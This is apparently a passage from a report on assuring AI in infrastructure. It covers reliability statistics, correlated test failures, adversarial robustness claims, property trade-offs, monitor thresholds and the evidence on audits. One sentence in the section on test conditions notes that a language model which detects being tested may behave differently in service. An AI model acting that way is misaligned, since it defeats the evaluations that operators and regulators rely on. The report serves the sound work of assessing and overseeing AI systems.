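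A simple protective layer lowers the reliability that tests of the AI have to demonstrate. Suppose a water company wants an AI-controlled tank to overflow less than once in a million fills. It could show that the AI starts to overfill the tank at most once in 1,000 fills, and that a float switch fails to stop it at most once in 1,000 attempts. That would take about 3,000 failure-free trials of each, instead of 3 million of the two together. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether safety-critical software needs extreme reliability.

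The multiplication works only if the two layers fail independently. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. A mechanical float switch has much less in common with the AI than a second neural network trained on the same records does.

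Gradual release adds evidence from real use. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what a passenger should believe about a newly certified airliner if 90% of new models meet a target of one accident in 10 million flights but 10% have one in 100:

Risk per flight = 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the same point about particle collider safety, and notes that experts at the time missed a significant flaw in one collider's safety argument.

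Strigini suggests supporting the main claim with a weaker "backup" claim. If engineers could show that even a bad model would crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Uneventful operation under close monitoring reduces it further. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI system practically never fails and a 10% chance that it fails at some unknown rate. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is at most about 1 in 25,000, whatever the unknown rate is, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure by then. The people served during those first 1,000 uses bear a larger risk, so the operator should start where a failure would do little harm.

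### When trials are not independent or not like real use

A system often makes the same mistake in repeated trials. The 2021 ONR report compares software that tracks people in video. Counted frame by frame, the best tracker missed about 24% of people. It also lost 22% of people for more than 80% of the time they were in view, which would almost never happen if its errors in each frame were independent. A thousand frames of one person can therefore be closer to one trial than to a thousand, as can forecasts for many substations during the same cold spell.

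Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculated that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long run without failures could come from a system that fails in clusters but has not yet met the conditions that trigger them, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering. They also found that testing does not help an assessor who starts with too little confidence, because further clean results eventually lower that confidence.

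Operators' records with the same product cannot always be added together. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which deals with space habitats, gives the rule of three for operating time and warns against applying it to pooled records from facilities that differ or can fail together. For example, 100 distributors that each went a year without a failure do not provide 100 independent years of evidence if they all had the same mild winter.

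Conditions in service can also differ from those in the test. Suppose a forecaster never fails on ordinary days but fails on one hot day in ten. If hot days make up 0.5% of the test, the measured failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If they make up 3% of days in service, the real rate is six times as high. A language model that detects when it is being tested may widen the gap between the measured and real rates by behaving differently in service.

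The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) estimates from rough assumptions that the machines could have run flawlessly for about 50,000 hours, while claiming even the lowest safety integrity level on the basis of operating experience takes 300,000. One fault appeared only when staff corrected an entry within eight seconds, so practised staff were more likely to trigger it than beginners.

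Even a much longer record may not carry over to a new setting. Ariane 4 rockets made 113 successful launches, but the first Ariane 5 broke up in 1996 after software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster sideways motion.

### What a clean result against attackers means

The rule of three covers failures that occur by chance, but an attacker looks for inputs the testers did not try. If one input in a billion is harmful, 30,000 random tests have about a 0.003% chance of including one. An attacker who knows how the model responds to small changes may find one quickly.

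*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a similar weakness in nuclear safety calculations. If analysts run a simulation 59 times with random inputs, they can be 95% confident that the worst of the 59 results is at least as bad as 95% of all possible results. But often only a small fraction of inputs is dangerous, and all 59 runs can miss those inputs.

Testers can still use statistics to describe how well a particular attack works. Suppose the hypothetical distributor's testers run their best attack on 300 randomly chosen evenings, and it never makes the forecast more than 9% too low. They can then be 95% confident that the same attack would cause a larger error on fewer than 1% of similar evenings, but a better attack might cause one on all of them.

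A claim of adversarial robustness should therefore describe how testers searched for attacks. The distributor could write: "In November, two testers who knew the model and the consistency check, and could alter readings from three weather stations, searched for four weeks and found no way to make the forecast more than 9% too low." The claim should include the date because attack methods improve, and many defences that had looked strong have failed against attacks designed for them. A formal proof gives a firmer result, but an attacker can still choose an input outside the range the proof covers or tamper with the model.

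### When improving one property makes another worse

An assessment can also mislead if it tests a change only for the property the change was meant to improve. Owotogbe and colleagues list accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability and cost among the things that can get worse when developers make a model more robust.

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. Madry and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training to raise a classifier's accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but its accuracy on normal images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that the benefits can be very uneven. Under attack, their adversarially trained classifier correctly identified 67% of cars but only 17% of cats, although it was trained on equal numbers of both.

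Less evidence of this kind comes from infrastructure. In the simulated water network described earlier, making leak detection more even across zones reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Adelard expects a similar trade-off with training data. A model trained on a narrow range of conditions may be more accurate at first but lose accuracy sooner as the plant changes.

If adversarial training slightly raised the hypothetical forecaster's average error, the whole increase could come from a few substations. The distributor should therefore retest every property after such a change and keep a separate limit for each.

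Stricter monitors can reduce safety as well as output. Adelard warns that unnecessary shutdowns could cancel the benefit of an AI system meant to detect faults early. Suppose a pumping station's AI gives one dangerous command a year. A monitor checks the AI every minute, and the operator is choosing between two settings for that monitor.

| Monitor setting | Dangerous commands missed | False shutdowns a year |
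|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5% | 5 |
| Tighter | 1% | 53 |

The tighter setting stops one more dangerous command every 25 years but causes 48 extra shutdowns a year. If each restart has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting a pipe, the extra restarts will cause a burst about every 21 years. The looser setting is therefore safer if a missed command does no more harm than a burst pipe.

### Does assurance reduce failures?

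No published study appears to have compared failures at infrastructure operators with and without an AI assurance programme. The case for these programmes therefore rests on the results of individual tests and on experience in other fields.

The best evidence that outside checks can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied California employers the state had chosen at random for inspection. Injury rates at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar uninspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These figures may not carry over to AI, because the inspectors could impose fines and were looking for well-understood hazards.

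How an auditor is chosen and paid also affects how much a passed assessment proves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. The experiment instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. This supports having the regulator appoint the assessor.

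Functional safety, the engineering of control systems that protect people and equipment, has useful incident data but few comparative studies. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. It traced 44% of them mainly to poor specifications and 20% to changes made after the system entered service. A tester who only checks a system against its specification would miss many faults in the specification itself. The incidents show where assessors should look for faults, but not how many failures assurance has prevented.

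Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied a demanding form of test coverage used in aviation to the software of one satellite. This took about 40% of the total testing time and revealed important errors that ordinary functional tests had missed. One satellite is too few to show how often the extra testing would find such errors.

Scheduled air travel is very safe, and its software is strictly assured. But aviation also has intensive pilot training and thorough accident investigation, so nobody can tell how much of the safety comes from software assurance. Certification has also failed badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor readings. The safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond quickly.

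The link between following a standard and having fewer failures is still partly theoretical. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that assurance works indirectly, by making people more confident that the software contains no faults, and propose experiments to test this. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some useful cases, and that engineers who only follow a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

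A direct study of AI assurance would need to be large. If each operator had one serious AI failure every ten years and assurance halved that rate, researchers would need about 460 operator-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 operators in each group, the study would take about nine years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller events, such as forecasts outside their limits, but operators with assurance programmes would probably notice and record more of these, so researchers would have to measure them the same way in both groups.

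### The costs of delay and of false confidence

Testing delays the use of tools that could reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk if human surgeons make many errors. Adelard's examples include an AI system that spares a worker from exposure to radiation.

An operator can estimate whether more testing is worth the delay. Suppose a leak detector would prevent six burst mains a year if it works properly, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would lead to 20 extra bursts.

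| Assessment | Chance of finding the fault | Bursts avoided by finding it | Bursts not prevented during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 60% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Six months | 80% | 1.6 | 3 |

The shorter assessment is worth doing, but extending it by four months is not. The operator would do better to release the detector in one district after two months and monitor it closely. If the fault could contaminate the water supply, even a small chance of finding it could justify the longer delay.

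A weak assessment can do more harm than none, because people act on it. Suppose a careless tester reports that a forecaster's average error is 3% when it is really 5%. The hypothetical distributor keeps spare capacity at three times the average error, so its planners would keep 9% instead of 15%. If the errors follow a normal curve, demand would then exceed the forecast by more than the spare capacity on about one day in 13, instead of about one in 100. Planners who knew that nobody had tested the forecaster might have kept 15%.
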